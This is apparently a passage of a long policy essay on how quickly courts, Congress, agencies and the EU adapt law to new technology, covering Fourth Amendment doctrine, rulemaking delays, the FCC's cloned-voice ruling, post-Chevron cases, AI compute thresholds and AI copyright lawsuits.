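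Kerr's 2011 article argues that the courts' rules look erratic because the Court is trying to preserve a balance between the police and the people they investigate, which he calls "equilibrium-adjustment." The Court tightens the rules when a new tool gives the police more power and loosens them when one helps criminals, which is why police can search a car without a warrant. In his view *Katz* and *Smith* are consistent, because a phone call replaced a private meeting, which the police could not enter without a warrant, and dialing replaced the trip to the meeting, which they could always watch. The later decisions in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also fit the theory, since police had never before been able to reconstruct the past movements of nearly everyone with a phone. A review of his later book on digital searches, *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, objects that he relies largely on analogies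 to the world before computers and offers no core value to settle hard questions.

Kerr concludes that the Court should usually wait until a technology stabilizes, because otherwise it may make an early mistake that is hard to undo. He thinks the Court would have reached the result in *Katz* much sooner if it hadn't ruled in 1928, though nobody can test that. The Court did wait in 2010, when it declined to decide whether a police officer had a right to privacy in messages on a work pager. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that "The-times-they-are-a-changin' is a feeble excuse for disregard of duty."

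Kerr also expected judicial delay to encourage Congress to act, but it didn't for GPS tracking or for phone searches during an arrest. His advice assumes that the technology will eventually stabilize, which AI may not do for a long time.

### Correcting rules that Congress can't override

When the Court finds that a technique isn't a search, Congress can still restrict it, as it did after *Olmstead*, *Miller* and *Smith*. But Congress can't remove a warrant requirement that the Court has based on the Constitution. Either Congress or the Court can therefore fix a ruling that protects privacy too little, but only the Court or a constitutional amendment can fix one that protects it too much.

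This is a good reason for a court to be cautious when it is unsure, since a narrow ruling can be corrected in more ways. But caution makes people under investigation depend on Congress, where criminal defendants rarely win. Kerr has also studied what judges do when a privacy statute already exists. Kahn-Fogel's *The Benefits of Using Investigative Legislation to Interpret the Fourth Amendment* explains that some courts use the statute as a guide to what the Constitution protects, while others treat it as a reason to deny constitutional protection. If the Sixth Circuit had taken the second view, it would have left the 180-day rule in place.

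The next table compares how long it took to correct each rule. For the last two rules, the count starts when the facts changed, roughly with the arrival of Gmail and of the iPhone.

| Rule | Clock starts | Response from Congress | Response from the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping isn't a search | 1928 | 1934, weakly | 1967 |
| The 1934 wiretap ban, with no means of enforcement | 1934 | 1968 | 1937, in part |
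| Police need no warrant for bank records | 1976 | 1978 | None |
| Police can search newspaper offices | 1978 | 1980 | None |
| Police need no warrant for dialed numbers | 1979 | 1986 | None |
| Police need no warrant for old e-mail | About 2004 | None; a bill died in the Senate | 2010, in one circuit |
| Police need no warrant for phone location records | About 2007 | None | 2018 |

Congress responded to the four court rulings in 4.25 years on average, close to the median for statutory overrides. Like the override figure, this average excludes rulings that Congress ignored, such as the one on aerial photographs. The courts responded to the three flawed statutes in under seven years on average. But the Court took 39 years to abandon its own rule in *Olmstead*, and Congress took 34 to replace its own wiretap ban. Each institution corrected the other's rules much faster than its own, though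 with so few cases this may be partly luck.

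## Agencies and statutes with built-in revision

A legislature can avoid some of these waits by delegating the job of keeping its statute current, usually to an agency. It can also build revision into the statute by letting officials adjust a number, requiring them to review the law on a schedule, or setting an expiration date.

### How an agency makes a rule

Federal agencies make most of their binding rules by "notice and comment," a procedure from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes a final rule. Much of the work happens before the proposal appears. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, described the process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009).

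The agency first decides whether it needs a rule. A statute may require one, a company may ask for one, or the staff may notice a problem. The staff gather information and write a concept paper for their managers. Officials told GAO that this early work has no fixed length and sometimes makes up a major part of the process.

Economists, lawyers and technical specialists then draft the proposal and a preamble giving the reasons for it. They also estimate the paperwork it will cause and its effect on small businesses. If the rule is significant, for instance because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, most agencies must send the draft to a White House office, which generally has 90 days to review it. In GAO's sample, the office reviewed twelve rules and ten changed as a result, five of those in the binding text.

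After the public comments, agency staff answer the important points, revise the draft, and may have to send it through White House review again. Anyone the final rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down. Judges may do so if the agency ignored a serious objection or didn't explain its choice, so agencies protect themselves by explaining at length.

### How long a rule takes

GAO picked 16 important rules at random from four agencies. They took about four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. A rule on private human space flight took just under two years, while one on the safety of sightseeing flights took just over five. Towns (2009), the chairman of the House committee that requested the audit, gave averages by agency in a letter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) averaged about one year, the Environmental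 Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven, each based on only four rules.

Other counts give shorter times. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from their first appearance in the government's published agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Agencies sometimes announce that they are considering a rule before they propose one, and rules with this extra step took 4.4 years, Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports. The step may not cause the delay, since agencies probably use it for the most complicated rules.

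Many scholars believe that agency rule-making has become slow and difficult, or "ossified," since the mid-1970s because courts, presidents and Congress kept adding requirements. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this using every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990. They found 2,718 final rules and measured the time from proposal to final rule.

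The department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them before 1976, but only about 40% afterward. Still, about 65% of the later rules were final within a year and 90% within about two, and only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. The department also issued over 50% more rules a year than before, and it still finished almost 88% of the rules it proposed. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence of serious ossification is weak.

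They add that some of the extra time may have been worth it. In 1959 the National Park Service could dismiss all public comments with one sentence saying it had considered the relevant matters. Its final rules grew from an average of 849 words in the early period to 4,014 in the later one, mostly because it had to explain its decisions.

The law professor Richard Pierce replied, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, that a "veritable army" of people who know individual agencies well consider ossification a serious problem. Both sides may be right, because they measure different things. Yackee and Yackee measure from the proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation before it, and they admit that they can't count rules that agencies were deterred from proposing.

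| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within a year, 90% within about two |
| Public Citizen | Rules with large economic effects | First listing on the agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| GAO | 16 important rules, 2006–2008 | Start of work | About 4 years on average |

Agencies would probably take longer to finish rules about AI than most other rules. The Interior Department's Fish and Wildlife Service finished almost all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but it finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules in that time. Those rules often depend on complicated scientific evidence or provoke political fights. Evidence about what an AI model can do is also complicated, and the companies involved are rich enough to fight rules they oppose. If a rule for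 a frontier model took four years, developers would have released several newer generations of models by the time it was finished.

Congress can speed up agency rule-making. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers rules from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules sooner when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and that a statutory deadline speeds them up further. Internal reforms seem to do less. AIN's *GAO: reforms have not sped FAA rulemaking* (2007) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration reorganized its rule-making in 1998 and that its median times got longer over the next three years.

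### Eighteen days: the ruling on cloned voices

An agency can act far faster when it only has to interpret an existing law. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. On February 2, the FCC decided that the 1991 robocall law covers AI-generated voices. The decision took effect nationwide when the FCC published it on February 8, 18 days after the calls.

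The FCC's speed depended on work it had already done. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that the commission had opened an inquiry on November 16, 2023, asking whether cloned voices fell under the old law. The ruling came 84 days later. The attorneys general of 26 states wrote in support, and no commenter opposed the conclusion.

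The wording of the statute mattered even more. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but doesn't define "artificial." The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A federal appeals court had already remarked in 2023 that the phrase would include a human-sounding voice generated by AI. The FCC could therefore act without changing the law, by issuing a declaratory ruling, which clarifies how existing law applies. If Congress had named a device in this clause, as it did when it defined an autodialer, the commission would have had much less room to interpret it.

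A declaratory ruling can interpret existing law but can't add new requirements. After this ruling, callers needed a person's consent before using an AI voice, because the old law already required consent for artificial voices. The commission also wanted callers to tell people that they were using AI, but no existing provision required that, so it needed notice and comment. By August, six months after the ruling, the FCC (2024) had only proposed such a rule.

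The FCC also didn't use the ruling against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls. It fined him $6 million in September 2024, but its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on a 2009 statute against faking the number a call comes from. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency didn't accuse Kramer of breaking the robocall law. Existing law already covered the worst part of what he did, so the ruling is mainly useful against callers who don't fake their number.

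### Chevron and Brand X: agencies that could change their minds

For forty years after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), American courts gave agencies wide freedom to update statutes by reinterpreting them. The case concerned the Clean Air Act, which required companies in some areas to get a permit for a new "stationary source" of pollution. In 1981 the EPA changed its definition so that a whole factory could count as one source. A company could then replace a boiler without a permit if the factory's total pollution didn't rise significantly. The Supreme Court held that if a statute doesn't answer a question, judges should accept any reasonable answer from the agency in charge, even if the agency used to give a different one.

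The Court went further in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). In 2000 the Ninth Circuit had held that companies selling internet access over cable were partly providing a "telecommunications service," so duties written for telephone companies could apply to them. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable internet was only an "information service," which wasn't subject to those duties. The Supreme Court let the FCC's reading replace the Ninth Circuit's because that court hadn't held that the statute was clear. Agencies could now replace some appeals court rulings, as Congress does with an override. The FCC acted less than two years after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, while the median override of a Supreme Court ruling takes more than four and a half years.

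But an agency that can revise a rule quickly can also keep reversing it, which can leave the law unsettled. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024, each time after a new president had taken office or the White House had pressed for the change.

### What the Supreme Court changed from 2024 to 2026

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Christiansen and Eskridge, who counted the overrides, had wrongly predicted in 2014 that courts would go on accepting updates by agencies.

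*Loper Bright* quoted *Wisconsin Central*, a railroad tax case, for the principle that a statute's meaning is fixed when it is enacted. The Court said judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. An agency that reinterprets an old law to fit a new technology meets neither condition. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's latest decision on broadband.

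A second ruling weakened the FCC in particular. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (June 2025), the Court held that trial judges deciding private lawsuits may reject an agency's interpretation of a statute, as NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* explains. Until then, many courts had treated FCC orders as binding unless someone challenged them in an appeals court soon after they were issued.

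The effects on the robocall law were immediate. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the FCC's requirement that people consent in writing to marketing robocalls (Womble Bond Dickinson, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). A federal judge in Maryland did the same in March (JD Supra, *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*). Trial courts also split over whether a text message is a "telephone call" (Kennedys, *Post-chevron chaos*), and the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Steidinger* didn't end the disagreement. In August 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey held that texts are calls, relying, like the Seventh Circuit, on what the words meant in 1991 (Backman and Taub, 2026, *A Text Is a Call?*).

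The AI-voice ruling can be challenged in the same way. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges because a clone of a real person's voice might not be "artificial" in the statute's sense. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that companies still need consent. TCPAWorld is probably right, since the FCC's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" and doesn't depend on courts deferring to the agency. Still, the ruling looked like a settled national rule in February 2024, and now any trial judge may reject it.

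After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in a detail, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. A week after *McLaughlin*, the Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that Congress may grant such powers broadly. The case concerned a fund that phone companies pay into to subsidize telephone and internet service. In 1996 Congress had described the service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and told the FCC to redefine it periodically as technology advanced. Six justices upheld the scheme because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. The three dissenters thought Congress had handed over its power to tax.

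The Court then changed who controls the agencies. Since 1887 Congress had set up commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), six justices held that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to reach dozens of similar commissions, though on the same day the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. *Slaughter* overruled a 1935 decision, so if the majority is right about the Constitution, the Court took 91 years to correct its mistake.

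A president can now push a commission to act quickly on AI, and the next president can push it to reverse course. White House review may also reach agencies that used to avoid it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent commissions to submit their significant rules for that review, and *Slaughter* makes such an order much harder to resist. The SEC, the only independent commission among the four agencies in GAO's sample, was by far the fastest, and its rules didn't go through White House review.

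Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurrence, both suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress could take back some of that power or require a larger majority of commissioners for each decision, but Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any cut in their power. Analysts who spoke to Roll Call doubted that Congress would respond at all.

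### Numbers that officials can change

After *Loper Bright*, a legislature that wants an agency to keep a law current should say so in the statute. Compute thresholds are an obvious candidate because they go out of date easily.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable models, whose developers have extra safety duties. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, can change this number by a "delegated act." It consults national experts and adopts a text, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission couldn't use one to drop the safety duties.

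The number is also only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model isn't that capable, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. This would have solved much of the problem in the earlier invented example, where a company trained a dangerous model with less than a third of the threshold. The regulator could have designated the model, so no judge would have had to stretch the words "more than 10²⁶."

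There is no public sign that the Commission has changed the threshold. It was still 10²⁵ when the duties for these models began in August 2025, although by outside estimates the largest models had already used more than ten times as much. The Commission may be keeping the threshold low on purpose, since that brings in more models and it can excuse the harmless ones.

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that only the legislature can change, by passing a bill. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the first recommendations aren't due until January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which covers much the same companies and takes effect on the same date, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that must report every year.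 Neither the recommendations nor the reports have had time to appear.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 without going back to the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The federal government also had an adjustable reporting threshold for a while. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and told the Secretary of Commerce to replace that figure with better criteria and keep them up to date. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because Congress doesn't vote on them.

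### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause can work for decades if it requires a decision as well as a report. When Congress banned the breaking of digital locks in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it expected the ban to sometimes block harmless uses, so it made the Librarian of Congress decide every three years which uses to exempt. The Librarian has completed nine rounds. In the latest, in October 2024, researchers asked for permission to get around the controls on generative AI models so that they could test the models for bias and other harmful output, but the Librarian didn't grant it. The Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian, thought that most of the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms and account bans rather than from the law on digital locks.

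That refusal may have been wrong, but it came on schedule, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. A court couldn't have considered the question until somebody sued, and Congress might never have considered it. But the clause only lets the Librarian grant exemptions for three years at a time, not rewrite the ban or legalize the sale of tools for breaking locks.

An expiry date puts more pressure on the legislature. When Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set some of them to expire at the end of 2005 and then renewed them several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using one of these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress revived them in a statute that ended that bulk collection. Without the deadline, supporters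 of the program could have blocked any change by doing nothing. In March 2020 the powers expired again, and Congress didn't renew them.

If a legislature is deadlocked, a rule with a review clause stays in force unchanged, while a rule with an expiry date lapses. An expiry date would therefore be risky for a duty to test dangerous models, since a divided Congress could end the requirement without a vote. It suits a restriction that lawmakers suspect may be unnecessary, or a power they fear.

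### The EU postpones its own law

The AI Act also shows what can go wrong when a detailed law comes early. Its longest chapter covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Developers have to manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and provide for human oversight. Most of these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices were to begin a year later.

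The Act describes the duties in general terms and leaves the engineering details to technical standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. As a result, the duties were about to apply to companies before the standards explained how to meet them.

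In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the high-risk duties for products by twelve months, to August 2, 2028.

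Critics of early legislation can fairly cite this. The lawmakers fixed the dates years ahead, without knowing how long the standards would take. They also had trouble foreseeing the technology. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

Still, the EU corrected the dates about eight months after the Commission proposed to, which is fast by the standards of American overrides. This correction was easier than most because the Commission and much of the industry wanted it, nobody was yet relying on the protections, and postponing a duty is simpler than rewriting it. The Omnibus made some changes of substance, including a new ban on "nudification" apps, but it left the basic design of the high-risk rules in place, so it is weak evidence of how fast the EU could replace them if they turned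 out to be badly designed.

The postponement also means that people who apply for jobs or loans wait longer for the protections. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that waited saved it, and all of them may take the next deadline less seriously.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates only as outer limits. The final law has fixed dates. A flexible start would have tied the duties to the cause of the delay, but companies wouldn't have known when to be ready, and the Commission could have postponed the duties by delaying its confirmation.

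### Dividing the work

If agencies, courts and legislatures are each bad at part of adapting the law to AI, they might do better by dividing the work. Scherer (2016) compared the three in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters choose them, but they know little about the technology. Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own and act before anyone gets hurt. Courts are good at determining who caused a particular injury, but they act only afterward, and a trial about one accident tends to emphasize a technology's risks over its benefits.

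Scherer is more skeptical about agencies than that summary suggests. When a technology is new, the only experts may be the people building it, and companies can pay them more than a government can. Experts on today's AI may also misjudge tomorrow's, because the field has changed direction several times. And by the time a rule has gone through notice and comment, the product may have already hurt people or become obsolete. These concerns still apply, though Scherer raised them when computers could barely hold a conversation.

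His solution gives each institution the work it does best. The legislature would set the goals and create an AI agency to certify systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, but it would limit the makers' liability if their system hurt someone. The makers of an uncertified system would have to pay for the harm even if they had been careful. The courts would decide each case.

The scheme's main attraction is that it would keep working when the agency fell behind. A company could still sell a new kind of model that the agency didn't yet know how to certify, and would pay for any harm the model did. The scheme shares a weakness with Dickinson's case for leaving AI to the courts, which is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Scherer also thought an agency could resist political pressure if Congress limited the president's power to dismiss its leaders, but after *Slaughter*, Congress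 probably can't do that.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures do more of the updating in advance by passing rules that take effect only if something happens later. A "trigger" would impose a duty when models reach a certain ability, a "sliding scale" would tighten it as they improve, and a "decision tree" would specify which laws apply depending on what happens. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would rise automatically, and if it created jobs, the law might improve sick leave instead. He also suggests banning developers from training models on research about human psychological weaknesses once the models pass a chosen benchmark.

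Several AI companies have already promised to add safeguards when their models reach particular abilities. Skladany's proposal would turn such promises into law for every company, with penalties. Companies would know in advance what the law would require if their models improved. The regulatory lag could shrink almost to nothing, because the legislature would have voted before the need arose.

Choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose a legislature had written in early 2026 that a duty begins when a model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3. In September GPT-6 Astra scored well below 90% under one test setup and above it under the other, so the company and the regulator could have argued about whether the duty had begun. Companies would also have a reason to keep a model's score just below the threshold. An official who can look at all the evidence is harder to fool than a fixed benchmark, but the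 law then depends on that official acting in time, a dependence Skladany hoped to avoid. The EU compromises by combining a numerical threshold with a power to designate models.

Skladany's broader examples include taxes, but lawmakers who can't agree on taxes today are unlikely to agree on them for several hypothetical futures. He thinks agreement may be easier because nobody has to guess which future will come. That may be true for safety duties, which many legislators support in principle but consider premature. It seems less likely for taxes on the rich.

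### The value of waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, disputes the assumption behind all these devices that a gap between law and technology should be closed. He borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that could build a factory now or next year may do better to wait, because it will know more about demand by then. A regulator who waits keeps the same kind of choice. Rinehart adds that the gap is smaller than it looks, since the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI.

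An invented example shows when he is right. A legislature thinks there is a 40% chance that a new AI product is dangerous. A safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm if it is. If it isn't, the rule would waste $40 million on redesigning the product, and repealing the rule wouldn't bring the money back. Acting now is worth, on average,

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = $16 million.

If the legislature waits a year, it will learn whether the product is dangerous and can regulate only if it is. A dangerous product would do $20 million of harm in the meantime, so the rule would then prevent only $80 million. Waiting is worth

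0.4 × 80 = $32 million,

twice as much as acting now.

But this assumes that the legislature will certainly act once it knows. If there is only a 40% chance that it will, waiting is worth $12.8 million, less than acting now. Waiting is better only if the legislature is more likely than not to act. A company that waits to build a factory can be fairly sure what it will decide next year, but Congress's record on overrides and the five years of failed bills after *Duguid* suggest that Congress can't.

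Acting now would also be better, even with a perfectly reliable legislature, if a dangerous product did more than $60 million of its damage in the first year. Rinehart expects critics to raise catastrophic risks, and answers that for these, detection matters more than prevention. Detection is useful only if somebody can then act, so his answer works best where an agency already has the power to respond.

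## Four AI problems timed in courts and legislatures

Rinehart's case for waiting depends on someone acting once a danger is clear. Four AI problems have now gone on long enough for us to check who acted and how soon. The lawsuits and rulings in the table are American, and some of the "firsts" are arguable.

| | Training on copyrighted works | Chatbots that harm minors | Sexual images made by AI | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
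|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public ability or harm | November 2022, ChatGPT | February 2024, a 14-year-old's suicide | Late 2017, face-swapped videos | May 2025, a model that might help make weapons |
| First lawsuit | May 2020, over a legal search tool | October 2024 | Criminal cases by 2023, a victim's suit in 2024 | None |
| First ruling | February 2025, on fair use | May 2025 | May 2023, a conviction | None |
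| First appeal ruling | September 2026 | None in the first case, which settled | 2005, on an edited photograph | None |
| First state statute | 2024, on disclosure only | May 2025, New York | 2019, Virginia | September 2025, California |
| First national or EU rule | EU, 2019 | EU, February 2025 | EU, 2024; US, May 2025 | EU, August 2024 |
| December 2026 | One appeals court has ruled; the main OpenAI case is undecided | State laws in force; early suits settled | US removal duty and EU ban in force | EU and California duties in force; New York's start in January |

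### Training on copyrighted works

Copyright owners didn't need a new law to sue AI companies. The Copyright Act already gives them the exclusive right to copy their works, and developers copy works to train on them. The Act also contains the main defense, fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the harm to the owner's market. They favor "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose. Congress wrote the four factors in general terms in 1976 and left judges to apply them, so a court could rule on AI training under the existing wording.

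The first suit over AI training began two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. It trained its software on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each pairing a legal question with passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to judgments in its Westlaw database.

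Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. The trial judge decided in September 2023 that a jury should hear the case, then postponed the trial two days before it was due to start. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. He held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that the copying wasn't fair use. This was the first American ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

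On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed with him in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like their original one, and it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The ruling came six years and four months after Thomson Reuters sued, about two and a half times the median for a federal appeal, and Ross was out of business by then.

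The ruling may not settle much for chatbots because, as the court stressed, Ross's tool only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in other AI cases almost at once.

Trial judges ruled on generative AI sooner. Authors sued Meta in July 2023 and Anthropic in August 2024, and two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in June 2025. Both found the training transformative and fair on the facts before them, but they disagreed about market harm, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, thought large numbers of AI-written books could damage the market for human-written ones, though the authors hadn't proved it. Judge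 William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, compared this worry to a complaint that teaching children to write creates competition for authors. A lawyer who represented Meta expects much of the remaining litigation to be about market harm, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*.

Alsup also held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and the settlement received final approval in the summer of 2026. The authors were paid quickly, within two years of suing. But because the case settled, no appeals court would review either half of Alsup's ruling, and the case set no precedent.

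The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI, has waited longer. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Combining the cases saves several judges from answering the same question, but it makes every plaintiff wait on one timetable. That timetable had already slipped by three weeks in March, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these suits.

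The same blog called music publishers' case against Anthropic the most likely to produce a ruling in 2026. The publishers say Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, on their lyrics. The judge seemed open to the fair-use defense at an October hearing, but at a later one she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

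If the Supreme Court took the Ross case and moved at the pace of *Aereo* and *Duguid*, it would rule between December 2027 and July 2028. The ruling would concern a search tool and would come more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

Legislatures in the United States have done less. The federal Copyright Act bars states from writing their own copyright rules, so California instead passed a 2024 law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Congress has not passed a statute on AI training.

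The EU legislated before the problem arose. A 2019 directive lets people copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out, and owners cannot opt out of copying for scientific research. Courts still have to decide how the directive applies to generative AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists a Hamburg ruling, now on appeal, that the directive's exception covers a nonprofit's training dataset, and a Munich ruling against OpenAI because its models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them. Lawmakers in 2019 had in mind software that analyzes texts, and their exception is a poor fit for models that can reproduce them.

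### The Justice Department asks for a ruling, and points to Congress

On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department filed a "statement of interest" in the OpenAI case. The government can file one in any lawsuit without being a party or asking permission, and the judge can ignore it (Sag 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

The department argues that training is fair use because a model learns statistical patterns from an article and doesn't use the copy to entertain or inform readers. It wants courts to consider separately whether a model's answers infringe. It also rejects Chhabria's worry about market harm, on the grounds that copyright protects an author's expression and doesn't protect the author from competition. The department adds in its 20-page filing that requiring "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage, according to Albanese's *U.S. Department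 of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026).

The Justice Department says Congress could create a licensing scheme if publishers want payment. In Walter (2026), *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It's Already Deciding*, a technology lawyer finds this odd, because the filing asks a judge to settle the main question before Congress considers it. The two positions are compatible, because a court can decide whether training infringes copyright but can't write a licensing scheme.

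After the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling on cable television, the film companies waited eight years for Congress to write a compromise. If Stein accepts the department's view and higher courts agree, publishers could face a similar wait.

Einer Elhauge's test, which favors the reading more likely to provoke a legislature, suggests the opposite ruling. Both sides are well organized. The publishers' supporters include the record industry, the actors' union and the Association of American Publishers, and the AI companies' include NetChoice and several library associations. But the companies would have more urgent reason to go to Congress if they lost, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes. They would also have the administration on their side, while the publishers, if they lost, would be asking Congress for a scheme that the administration has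 already called harmful. A ruling against the companies, which the department opposes, is therefore the one most likely to make Congress act. But it would also be the more disruptive ruling if Congress did nothing, and Elhauge's test applies only when the legislature's wishes are unclear.

The filing may not reflect the whole government's view. It surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn's *Scoop* (2026), and the Copyright Office had earlier accepted the theory of market harm that the department rejects. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reported the Times' reply that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators.

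A win for OpenAI wouldn't settle the law abroad either. The EU AI Act requires developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Under Recital 106, which explains the duty, it applies wherever the training took place. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, says lawmakers drafted the recital to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training under looser rules.

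### Chatbots that harm minors

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google under ordinary Florida law on defective products, negligence and wrongful death, which does not mention AI.

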